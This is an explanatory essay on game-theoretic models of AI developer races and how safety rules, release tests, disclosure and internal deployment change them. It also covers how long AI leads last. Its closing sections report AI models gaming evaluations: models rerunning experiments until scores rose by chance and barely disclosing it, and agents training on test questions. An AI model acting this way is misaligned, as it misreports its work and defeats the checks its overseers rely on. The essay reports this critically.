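Suppose the correlation is perfect, so that either both systems are safe or neither is, and the chance that they are unsafe is 55 percent. A safe system earns 100 per period for a developer that has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs it 100 in liability. Two developers that release at the same time split either sum equally. Tests catch every unsafe system, and a developer that releases first keeps 75 percent of the market.

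- If both test first, there is a 45 percent chance that each earns 50 in the second period, which is worth 22.5.
- If both release now, there is a 45 percent chance that each earns 50 in both periods and a 55 percent chance that each loses 50. That is worth 45 − 27.5 = 17.5.
- A developer that releases alone has a 45 percent chance of earning 100 and then 75, and a 55 percent chance of losing 100. That is worth 78.75 − 55 = 23.75.
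- The developer it leaves behind has a 45 percent chance of earning 25, which is worth 11.25.

A developer does better by releasing now than by testing, whether its rival tests (23.75 rather than 22.5) or releases (17.5 rather than 11.25). Both therefore release and get 17.5 each. If both had tested, each would have got 22.5 and they would have avoided a 55 percent chance of disaster.

When tests are perfect, Choi and colleagues find that developers release regardless of what the rival does if the gain from being first exceeds the average first-period loss from an untested release. In the example, the loss is 10, since 45 − 55 = −10. The gain is the chance that both systems are safe, multiplied by what the early developer earns beyond an even split, or 0.45 × 25 = 11.25. The gain exceeds the loss when the early developer keeps more than 72 percent of the market.

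Correlation between the two systems' dangers makes the race worse because a lead is useful only if the rival stays in the market. If the dangers were independent, both systems would be safe only 20 percent of the time, and the gain from keeping 75 percent of the market would fall from 11.25 to about 5. Neither developer would then release without testing first if it expected the other to test.

The next table changes the market share and, in the last row, the accuracy of the tests.

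| Share the early developer keeps | Unsafe systems that tests catch | Both test | Both release | Releases alone | Tests while rival releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 100% | 22.5 | 17.5 | 23.75 | 11.25 |
| 65% | 100% | 22.5 | 17.5 | 19.25 | 15.75 |
| 55% | 88% | 16.3 | 17.5 | 14.75 | 20.25 |

### Releasing for fear that the rival will

When the early developer keeps 65 percent of the market, a developer that expects its rival to test will test too, because it gets 22.5 by testing and only 19.25 by releasing alone. If it expects the rival to release, it will also release, because it then gets 17.5 rather than 15.75. There are therefore two equilibria, one in which both test and one in which both release. Choi and colleagues attribute the second to fear of missing out, and find that it can occur when the gain from getting in first is between half the first-period loss and all of it.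 Half is enough because two developers that release together share the loss. In the example, this range runs from 61 to 72 percent of the market, and below 61 percent both developers test.

A compulsory test needs much less enforcement here than in the first row. Once each developer believes the other will obey, neither gains by evading the test. At 75 percent, however, a developer would gain 1.25 by being the only one to evade the test, so the law would need a penalty.

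### Waiting to learn from the rival

The last row shows the opposite problem. When one developer releases, the other learns for free whether its own system is safe, which is worth more than a small loss of market share. Each would therefore like the other to release first, but releasing alone is worth only 14.75, compared with 16.3 when both test. Both therefore test, although both would earn more if both released.

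This happens when tests are unreliable, the lead is small and the danger is fairly high. In the example, it happens only if the chance that the systems are unsafe is between about 54 and 56 percent. If tests caught only 75 percent of unsafe systems, the range would be about 57 to 64 percent.

Each developer's hope that the other will go first is also a problem mainly for the developers. By the paper's formulas, society is better off in this example if both wait, as long as the damage from an unsafe system is more than about 1.06 times what a safe one is worth to society in one period. If the damage could be catastrophic, nobody should object to this incentive to wait.

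### What the test does to the lead

If the law requires both developers to test, each gets 22.5 in the first two rows. They enter the market together, so neither has a lead. The equalization argument works almost as well here as it did for hockey helmets, because these developers can get ahead only by releasing an untested system.

The test has to be good, though. In the model, each developer keeps its test results to itself. If each test catches 88 percent of unsafe systems and both developers' systems share a flaw, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.88², or about 23 percent. If a warning from one test stopped both releases, the flaw would get through only when both tests missed it, about 1.4 percent of the time. A law that required developers to share warnings could therefore matter nearly as much as the test.

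Choi and colleagues put liability first among their recommendations. They say a developer should pay for the same fraction of the harm as it receives of the benefit, so if a safe system is worth four times as much to society as to its developer, the developer should pay for a quarter of the harm. In the example, raising liability from 100 to 125 would stop a developer from releasing alone at any market share. Both developers might still release, each fearing that the other would, if the early one kept more than 76 percent of the market. The weakness is that no company could pay for a quarter of the harm from a real catastrophe.

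They also want governments to shrink the lead and make AI systems less alike, for example by supporting openly available models and giving academic researchers more computing power and data. But they doubt that governments can change these conditions enough, particularly when developers release early out of fear. They conclude that direct regulation based on risk assessment, such as the EU's AI Act, may be justified.

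### A pass mark or a waiting period

The two developers in this model are ready for testing on the same day, which rarely happens in practice. A fixed waiting period delays everyone equally, so a developer that finishes its AI system a month before its rival stays a month ahead. Under a pass mark, a developer may release its system as soon as it is safe enough. If the developer that finished first needs four more months to reach the mark and its rival needs two, the rival releases a month earlier. Safety work can therefore lead to an earlier release under a pass mark, but not under a waiting period. A pass mark doesn't remove the advantage of being first, though, and a developer with a safe system still gains by finishing it sooner.

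Qi (2026) compares the two rules in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, a preprint marked "preliminary and incomplete." In the model, systems improve with time, and better systems do less harm. In Qi's numerical example, the first developer to release takes 70 percent of the market. Without a rule, both developers release at time 0.38, when quality is about 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. Society would do best if they waited until time 2.64, when quality is about 0.93.

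Qi finds that a minimum quality of 0.93 achieves this best outcome. The reasoning holds for two identical developers, since neither can release before 2.64 and neither gains by waiting longer. But a developer that was 10 percent faster would reach that quality at 2.40 and take 70 percent of the market. Being slightly ahead rather than tied would also be worth more than twice as much as at the old release date, because the winner would have a better product to sell. Qi's developers can't speed up in response, since only time improves their systems, but real developers could buy chips and hire researchers to reach the minimum sooner.

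Qi also claims that waiting periods make systems worse. Under such a rule, a developer announces that its system is finished, stops improving it, and releases it after the required wait. According to Qi, developers will announce earlier by the length of the wait, so they will release a less finished system on the same date as they would have without the rule.

Qi's assumptions give no good reason to think that waiting periods reduce safety. The wait delays income equally for the developer that goes first and the one that goes second, so it multiplies both payoffs by the same factor, which cancels when a developer compares them. Both would still announce at 0.38 and release the same system, only later. If they could keep improving their systems during the wait, they would announce earlier, but the systems they released would be no worse than before. However, the corrected model also suggests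 that a wait does little to improve a system its developer has stopped working on.

A wait before general release may still help people outside the company, even if the model doesn't change. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which the company first shared with selected organizations, found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in a few weeks. Finding such flaws is now quicker than fixing them, so the extra time could be valuable to defenders.

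### How much of a gate Amodei's test would be

Amodei's essay describes a pass mark, but the detailed plan that accompanied it, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), is looser. Developers would test their own models and publish the results at release. They would also publish a risk report at least every six months, and an independent evaluator would regularly review the latest report. A model could be on sale for months before that review appeared. Anthropic says the plan relies partly on companies' own tests because a mature industry of outside evaluators doesn't exist yet.

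The framework lists actions an agency could then take, such as fining the developer, forbidding it to deploy further models or, in extreme cases, restricting models already in use. In Choi and colleagues' terms, these measures are closer to liability than to a compulsory test, because they punish an unsafe release but don't prevent a developer from releasing early.

Speed would also depend on who did the testing. Anthropic warns of "evaluator shopping," in which companies choose the least demanding evaluator. A developer in a hurry would have a strong reason to do this. Anthropic suggests that agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random.

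### Models at work before their release

A developer can benefit from a model long before releasing it. *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, whose median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) quote Anthropic's statement that staff used the model widely in the later stages of its development.

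There are signs of the same thing at OpenAI. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, pointed to an OpenAI chart showing that the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from about $150 in July to about $600 in late August. Willison guesses that staff had gained access to GPT-6 Astra before its release.

A release test doesn't reduce the advantage a developer gains from using its new model internally, and may prolong it. Suppose the model makes the developer's research 50% faster. During a three-month test, the developer gains six weeks of extra progress while no outsider can use the model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes internal use as "upstream" of release because it shapes which models a company can sell later, and when.

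The gap is a particular problem for Amodei's fourth category, automated research. If a model failed the test because it could greatly speed up AI research, blocking its release would leave only its developer able to use it for that purpose. Anthropic's framework does require risk reports to cover internal models that are substantially riskier than the ones on sale. It also refers to models that a company "deploys internally," so an agency might interpret its power to forbid deployment as covering internal use, but the framework doesn't make this explicit.

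American law has the same gap. According to Kwon and Casper, California and New York require quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but they don't define how extensive that use must be or give regulators a way to verify the summaries. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so internal use wouldn't count as deployment. Large developers would still have to explain how they decide whether to use a model internally.

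Lawmakers could require a model to pass the test before staff used it for research. That would be harder to run than a release test. Kwon and Casper point out that companies can change internal systems continuously, which leaves no obvious date for a test. Some internal use also helps with safety. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited use by staff exposed failures that the company's tests before deployment had missed. The company paused access and used what it had learned to build new tests.

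Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison quotes, suggested a different rule in June 2026, under which the company with the best model would not use it for frontier research but everyone else would have access to it. Howard argues that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing. That is too strong, because rivals could use the model to catch up and then overtake its maker. But the rule would remove the leader's private advantage, which a release test would not do.

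Disclosure would be a smaller step. Charnock and colleagues want developers to report what their internal models can do, which tasks they perform and how long they work without human direction. They warn that news that a developer has shifted much of its computing power to internal use could push rivals to speed up their own AI research, so they recommend giving such details to regulators or to outsiders bound by confidentiality agreements. Such reports would help a regulator see a hidden lead, but rivals would still have to guess at it.

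## Can an equal rule make the race fiercer?

A rule can treat every developer alike and still change how close the rivals are, how many of them remain, what they know about each other and which companies do the safety work. Any of these changes can make the race faster or more dangerous, as leveling costs did in the contest that the faster developer always won, but each can also have the opposite effect.

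### How close the rivals are

In the 2013 model, a close race is dangerous because a leader with almost no lead takes almost no precautions. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a close race can also be safer than one with a wide lead.

In their model, two states compete to be the first to use a new technology successfully, and each may learn more about it over time. The leading state can use the newest version it can build, use an older version that it understands better, or wait. A state one step behind can build only one version, which it understands poorly. Using a newer version makes a state more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster, which would hurt both states equally. A state that fully masters the technology wins with no risk of disaster.

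The table shows calculations for two cases, with inputs from the ranges Stafford and colleagues chart. The middle rows give the chances of success and of disaster each time a state uses the technology.

| | Moderate rivalry | Bitter rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| How bad losing is, compared with a disaster | 30% | 95% |
| Leader's newest version: success, disaster | 76%, 19% | 14%, 11% |
| Leader's older version: success, disaster | 45%, 5% | 12%, 1% |
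| Laggard's only version: success, disaster | 31%, 19% | 2%, 11% |
| Overall risk of disaster with one state ahead | 10% | 44% |
| Overall risk of disaster once the states are level | 20% | 7% |

In the moderate rivalry, the laggard would rather lose than take a 19 percent risk, so it waits, and the leader can use its older version. If the laggard catches up, both switch to the newest version, because the state with the stronger version gets the first chance to win.

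In the bitter rivalry, the laggard has little to lose, so it gambles on a version that is over five times as likely to cause a disaster as to succeed. If it catches up, it can use the older version instead, which is much safer and more likely to work.

With these numbers, the laggard gambles only if it thinks losing is at least 86 percent as bad as a disaster. That might be true of hostile states, but it seems unlikely for companies, since a company can survive a rival's success. A close race between AI developers is therefore more likely to add to the danger, although in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that are level may both pause.

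A safety rule delays a careless developer more than its rival, so it narrows the gap if the careless developer is ahead and widens it if that developer is behind. Requiring developers to publish their safety research, as the AI Futures Project proposes, would narrow the gap whenever the research also made models more capable.

A rule that brings rivals level can still leave them safer than before. In the 2013 model with *e* = 1, a leader ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2 without a floor. If a floor of 0.4 also erased its lead, it would choose 0.4. But a leader that started 0.5 ahead would lower its safety level from 0.5 to 0.4.

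Making a technology safer can also raise the overall risk of disaster. Suppose the two moderate rivals are level and the newest version has a 22 percent chance of causing a disaster. Both then use the older version, and the overall risk is 9 percent. If safety research cuts the newest version's danger to 19 percent, both switch to it, and the overall risk rises to 20 percent. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. The overall risk falls below the original 9 percent only once research cuts the newest version's danger below about 8 percent. A rule could prevent risk compensation by forbidding any version with more than, say, a 10 percent chance of disaster.

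### How many developers there are

A fixed compliance cost may drive some developers out. Suppose three developers enter the earlier lottery for a prize of 100, each paying 1 per unit of speed. Each buys 22.2 units and makes a profit of 11.1. If each must also pay a fixed safety cost of 12, one of them leaves. The remaining two speed up to 25 units each, but combined speed falls from 66.7 to 50.

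Established AI developers are unlikely to leave over compliance costs if these are only about 1 percent of the cost of training a model, which is the higher of the figures Scott Alexander reported. The costs are more likely to deter newcomers. Other rules could attract newcomers, for instance by giving them free access to published safety research.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a race with fewer firms is safer. In their model, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts some of it from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Past a critical number of firms, even the firm that achieves AGI can expect to end up worse off, yet all of them keep racing. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the economists, explained in an announcement by UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as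 well take part and hope to win. Players in Tan's model deploy at an expected loss for the same reason.

The effect of a costly rule on the firms that stay also depends on the critical number. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers the danger when there are fewer firms than that number and raises it when there are more. Dziuda says that extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms because each can then pursue both safety and speed. So if only a few firms are racing, a rule that takes up a lot of their resources and achieves little could delay AGI but make it more dangerous.

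Gan also finds that more developers make the race riskier, but in that model each new developer brings its own chips instead of taking a share of a fixed pool. The threshold in the table is how much hazard another month of waiting must remove before a racing developer will accept the wait.

| Developers | Threshold per month | Research share | Months to finish | Risk of catastrophe | Threshold if each developer adds a fixed hazard |
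|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 | 53% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18.0 | 75% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 | 81% | 8.0% |

The threshold rises partly because each developer has more rivals that could take the prize. It also rises because Gan's main version keeps the industry's total hazard the same at a given research share, however many developers there are. Each developer therefore contributes a smaller part of the hazard, and reduces it less by slowing down alone.

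The last column is calculated from Gan's alternative formula, which assumes that every developer adds a fixed amount of hazard. The threshold now peaks at three developers. With five, it is 7.5 percent, the same as with two, so five developers would choose the same research share as two but together create two and a half times as much hazard. Total risk still rises with the number of developers in all the cases Gan calculates this way, from one developer to five.

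Polborn, one of the economists who found the critical number, had earlier reached a different result in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). That paper models developers that choose how tightly to restrict their own technology. Looser restrictions help a developer win the prize, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe that destroys everyone. The risk depends only on the loosest restrictions any developer chooses.

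Suppose the prize is worth a tenth of each developer's loss from a catastrophe, and a developer with technology 10 percent stronger than its only rival's is about 17 times as likely to win. If risk rises in proportion to how loose the developers' restrictions are, the chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is 42 percent with two developers, 40 percent with three and 38 percent with five. Polborn's formula gives 32 percent for five, but it only rules out gains from small changes. At that level, any one of the five would gain by loosening its own restrictions by 10 percent.

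More rivals reduce the risk here because a developer that loosens safety slightly is less likely to beat all of them, while a catastrophe is just as fatal to each developer however many there are. The effect is small in this example, but it is the opposite of Gan's.

The effect also depends on which developer leaves. In Polborn's model, all the developers end up with equally loose restrictions, since one that was stricter than another could loosen its restrictions without adding to the risk. The developer that values the prize most determines how loose the restrictions are. If a compliance cost drove that developer out, the others could become more careful, provided at least two remained. If it drove out a small, careful developer, the rest would become slightly more reckless.

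### What developers learn about each other

Many safety rules, including the one Bores proposed, require developers to report on their plans or serious incidents. Reports that reveal progress can change how hard rivals race. Armstrong and colleagues found that a winner-take-all race can be riskier when all teams know each other's capabilities than when each team knows only its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that this effect depends on how much a small lead matters.

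In their model, states compete less when they discover they are far apart, but drop their precautions when they discover they are close. With an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is riskier only when decisiveness is above 6, the level at which a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning. Below that level, luck matters more, so a state gains less by cutting corners against a close rival, and public knowledge is safer. A safety floor also favors public knowledge, because close rivals can no longer drop all their precautions.

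Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War races. After the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States rushed its own satellite program and launched a satellite four months later. Secrecy made the missile race worse. The U.S. Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. By the time the United States learned otherwise, in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. A few chosen examples can show that both effects can occur, but not which is more common.

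Even a warning about danger can reveal a developer's progress. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a developer that finds proof of a dangerous capability in its own AI. If it publishes a warning, defenders can protect themselves, but a rival may guess that the developer is ahead and speed up. In Ding's example, 70 percent of developers that make such a discovery have reached an advanced stage. The rival gains by speeding up if it thinks the chance that the developer has reached that stage is above 60 percent.

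When warnings are voluntary, advanced developers stay silent more often because they have more to lose if a rival speeds up. They warn about 18 percent of their dangerous findings, while other developers warn about 28 percent. As a result, only 60 percent of warnings come from advanced developers, and the rival speeds up after 61 percent of warnings. If the law required a public warning for every dangerous finding, 70 percent of warnings would come from advanced developers, and the rival would always speed up.

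The next table compares the chance of an accident under different rules. The last two rows extend Ding's example to compulsory reporting. Both rows for voluntary reporting include a reward for reporting.

| Reporting rule | Chance that the rival speeds up after a public warning | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| No warnings | – | 3.60% |
| Voluntary, public only | 61% | 3.58% |
| Voluntary, public or confidential | 8% | 3.44% |
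| Compulsory and public | 100% | 3.80% |
| Compulsory and confidential | – | 3.20% |

Confidential reports do best when compulsory, even though Ding assumes that they reach fewer defenders. Compulsory public warnings do worst because a rival that speeds up after a warning adds 4 percentage points to the chance of an accident, while defenders remove only 3. If defenders could remove more than 4, compulsory public warnings would also make an accident less likely than no warnings.

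Ding also proves that voluntary warnings lower the risk of an accident if the developer's only reason for giving them is to prevent one. The developer would suffer from the accident too, so it wouldn't choose to give a warning that made one more likely. A legal duty to warn the public doesn't guarantee a lower risk.

Little evidence shows how AI developers respond to each other's warnings. Ding notes that OpenAI expanded its program of trusted access to cybersecurity tools shortly after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, but public records can't show whether the announcement affected OpenAI's release schedule. The evidence that OpenAI responds to news of progress is clearer. The company reported that it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere.

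Sharing the research itself could have the opposite effect from sharing news about it. Gan considers an ideal form of open source in which every developer publishes its capability findings at once. One developer's research then advances all of them together, so it can't improve that developer's odds of winning the prize. Each developer also takes into account all the danger its research adds. The average research share falls from 50 percent to 0.06 percent, the same as under Gan's common speed rule.

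In practice, publication would fall well short of this. Gan points out that developers could publish late or keep some research private, and that foreign rivals could use what they published. Stafford and colleagues add that openness can turn a developer with no hope of winning into a capable one, which may then take risks it would not have taken before.

Disclosure can still help developers that are trying to hold back together, since hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain.

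### Which companies do the safety work

A safety floor can also shift safety work between the company that builds an AI model and the one that adapts it for a particular use. A simplified version of Laufer and colleagues' theoretical model, with performance left out, shows why a weak floor on the adapter can backfire.

Suppose each unit of safety in the final product brings in revenue of 1, which the builder and the adapter split equally. The builder adds safety first, and each company's cost is the square of the amount it adds. Each company stops at 0.25, where a little more safety would cost as much as the company's half of the extra revenue. The final product has a safety level of 0.50.

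| Floor on the builder | Floor on the final product | Builder's contribution | Final safety | Builder's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| None | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

In the second row, the law requires the adapter to bring the final product's safety up to 0.40. The builder knows this and contributes nothing. It still receives half the revenue and earns slightly more than before, while the adapter pays for all the safety work. The final product is less safe than without any law.

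Laufer and colleagues find that a floor can reduce safety only when it is no higher than the level the companies would have reached without it. In this example, a floor above 0.50 would make the product safer, but the adapter would bear the whole cost and might abandon the product. Safety also doesn't fall when the law sets a floor only for the builder, as the third row shows, although the builder then loses money by doing more safety work.

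With suitable safety floors on both companies, the product is safer and both earn more. Neither would do this much safety work voluntarily, because each pays the full cost of its own work and receives only half of the revenue from it. If the builder voluntarily raised its contribution to 0.40, the adapter would still add only 0.25. The two floors commit both companies to contributing more.

The model has only one builder, but in a race between several, each could drop the same safety work without losing ground to the others. If safety work also made it more expensive to improve performance, dropping it would give each builder a reason to develop a more capable AI system.

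An adapter can't do all of a builder's safety work, however. A company that sells medical software can check the advice its product gives, but it may be unable to tell whether the underlying model could help someone make a weapon. If a builder left such tests to its customers, it's possible that nobody would do them.

### Which effects depend on the model

In each of these race models, developers tend to take more risk when the prize is larger or enmity is greater. In the models by Gan, Polborn, and Emery-Xu and colleagues, they also tend to take more risk when a small lead counts for more. These effects are the most general, and a safety floor doesn't remove their causes.

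The effects of a close race, additional developers and disclosure are less certain because each can increase or reduce risk. A close race can reduce risk when losing is nearly as bad as a disaster. The effect of adding a developer depends on whether it brings new danger and resources or divides the existing ones. Disclosure can slow rivals or speed them up, depending on how much luck matters and whether they receive research they can use or only learn that they are behind.

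The danger from a weak floor also depends on assumptions, in particular that customers pay for safety and that adapters can do the builder's share of the work. But this danger is easier to avoid than the others, because lawmakers choose which companies must meet the floor and can find out how safe products already are before setting its level.

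## How large is the reward for being first in AI?

The race models assume very different prizes. In Gan's model, the winner gains three times the value of an ordinary AI business. In the model by Han and colleagues, the prize can be worth 25 times what developers earn along the way, or almost nothing by comparison, depending on how far away it is. Equal safety costs do much more good when the prize is small or distant, so the case for a safety floor depends partly on what a developer can gain by being first.

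### What might keep a leader ahead

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) compares AI with earlier digital platform markets. Many of those markets also began with a first mover and years of costly competition, and ended with one or a few companies earning monopoly profits. Some causes of that outcome are present in AI, but others are much weaker.

User data is one of the weaker forces. People who use a chatbot supply prompts and corrections that its developer can train on, so a popular model might improve faster and become more popular still. Choi and colleagues think this matters most for unusual requests, which a developer can't foresee. Korinek and Vipra accept that this feedback loop exists but say that such data "is not the main source of quality gains." The loop can favor a follower if each additional conversation helps much less than the last. For example, if every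 tenfold increase in conversations improves a model by the same amount, a follower with 10 million conversations needs 90 million more for the next improvement, while a leader with 100 million needs 900 million more. Neither paper measures how much user data has improved any model, so the idea that it creates a lasting lead is conjecture.

The evidence for switching costs is somewhat better. Korinek and Vipra argue that habit makes it much harder for a rival to win users over. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's products took 39 percent of spending on generative AI, and Microsoft's, which used OpenAI's models, took another 30 percent. Google had 7 percent. But GPT-4, OpenAI's model at the time, was clearly the best available, so customers may have been paying for a better product rather than staying out of loyalty.

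By September 2024, 14 companies had models that beat the original GPT-4, but OpenAI was still well ahead in users and revenue. Customers may have stayed out of habit, or OpenAI's reputation may have brought in customers who never compared models. OpenAI's newer models may also still have been slightly better than anyone else's. We can't tell from the sales figures which explanation is right.

Some users switch quickly. Jozefiak (2026), in *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex*, describes going back to OpenAI's coding tool within a week of a new release, despite running a personal AI agent entirely on Anthropic's models. Jozefiak is only one enthusiast, and most customers probably follow new releases less closely. Choi and colleagues expect switching to become harder as personal agents learn their users' preferences and habits, which is plausible but a forecast.

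The need for capital and computing power is the best-measured barrier to new competitors. According to Korinek and Vipra, the computing power used to train leading models had grown about fourfold a year for 15 years, and spending on it had grown about threefold a year. Rising costs can reduce the number of companies the market can support. Suppose AI developers together earn $12 billion a year above the cost of running their models, and each must spend $2 billion a year to stay at the frontier. The market can then support six developers. If that cost triples while earnings double, it can support only four. Korinek and Vipra don't know whether costs or earnings will grow faster.

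High costs protect the companies that can pay them, whether or not they were first. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and 17 months later it had a model in the top three of a popular ranking. Researchers like to work where there are plenty of chips and good colleagues, so newcomers have to pay extra to hire them. But researchers can leave and take what they know with them. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's closest rivals.

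### How quickly leads disappear

Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top model has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median one has stayed on top for about seven weeks. These figures are for individual models, so a company can lead for longer by replacing its own best model.

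By October 2026, models from three companies had very close scores. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 169 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon at 166. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, so the 3-point gap equals about 2.4 months of progress.

Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and two days later Epoch AI gave it a record score of 174 in its newsletter. That was 5 points above the old record, or four months of progress at the usual pace. By November 17, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. The companies' previous flagships, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, had come out on September 1 and 3, according to Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026).

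A single score also hides that different companies lead in different fields. Lee shows in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that when GPT-6 Astra first topped the index, it held the record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 by 3 points in software engineering. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in November on a test covering fields from chip design to law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. They add that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks, so customers won't necessarily choose the best model.

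A slightly better model also does not satisfy users much more often. In the 2024 ranking that Korinek and Vipra used, people compared two models' answers to the same request. The top model's answer had about a 52 percent chance of beating the second-ranked model's and a 57 percent chance of beating the fifth's. Equal safety costs slowed the race in contests where luck was important but sped it up where the faster developer nearly always won. If customers choose as loosely as these users did, competition for sales is more like the lottery, where luck matters, than the all-pay auction. The comparison is rough, because a company buying a model for thousands of employees may choose more carefully than a person judging one answer.

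Prices suggest that a lead in AI earned little in 2024. Many observers thought that developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. Economists call this Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical products undercut each other until almost no profit is left. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 was more capable than Fable 5.1 but cost less, at $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $40 per million of output. The price cut is weaker evidence of thin profits, because the new model may also cost less to run.

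Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit how long a leader can charge extra. On a cybersecurity version of the index, Mantell and Stewart put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the best closed models. The practical gap may be larger, because open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks when Epoch tested models on its own office work.

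Although the leads are short, delay can still put a developer at a disadvantage because the lead changes often. If the top spot changes hands every seven weeks, a developer that spends three extra months on testing while its rivals carry on may miss nearly two turns at the top, though each turn may be worth little. These figures cover only models that outsiders can test, and a company could have a longer lead in models it hasn't released.

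### AI that speeds up AI research

The most plausible route to a lasting lead is AI that helps build better AI. A developer with such AI might finish its next model sooner, and that model would speed up research further. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* explains that AI systems already write code, run experiments and sometimes test their own ideas, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. If AI did all of this without people, that would be recursive self-improvement. Korinek and Vipra warn that such a loop could leave competitors ever further behind and create a large monopoly.

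The loop doesn't necessarily lengthen a lead in time, though. Suppose two developers follow the same path, one of them 2.4 months behind, and both speed up as their models improve. The follower still reaches each level 2.4 months after the leader, but the gap in capability grows. At 15 index points a year, a 2.4-month lead is a gap of 3 points. If research goes ten times as fast, the gap is 30 points, or two years of progress at the old pace.

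A gap that large might let the leader take most of the market or buy up scarce chips before the follower reached the same level ten weeks later. The follower would then fall more than ten weeks behind. The lead would shrink if the follower could copy the leader's discoveries. The capability gap would also shrink if further advances became so much harder that research slowed despite better AI.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, has partly measured the loop inside one company. It spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main finding that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9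 times depending on how METR analyzes the data, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR tentatively credits AI with about 80 percent of the current acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

This loop does not yet seem to be giving Anthropic a lasting lead, since OpenAI matched its best public model within days in November. A likely reason is that OpenAI has a similar loop. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that AI agents in the company's research organization put in 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours of human labor. In June, the agents were still doing less work than the people. These figures measure effort rather than useful results, but they show that Anthropic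 is not the only company automating its research.

### Can AI do the inventing?

Faster coding and experiments may not be enough for runaway progress if people still have to supply the ideas. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's direct test of whether AI can supply those ideas. Researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on specialized AI chips and asked them to invent a training method. The researchers then compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

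Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15 percent after the researchers accounted for how much it slowed training. Sol also seems to have copied earlier methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both models reran almost identical experiments until they got better scores by chance, and disclosed this barely or not at all in their write-ups. A company that relied on such research would need people to check every result.

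Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, didn't match the human method, even though it was probably in their training data. So carrying out the idea must be difficult for them, as well as coming up with it. However, the test covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

Scores rose quickly in an earlier test in which AI agents trained smaller models. Import AI's *LLMs training other LLMs* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.9 percent in September 2025 and the later Opus 4.6 scored 23.2 percent. Human teams scored 51.1 percent. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, so scores like these need checking too.

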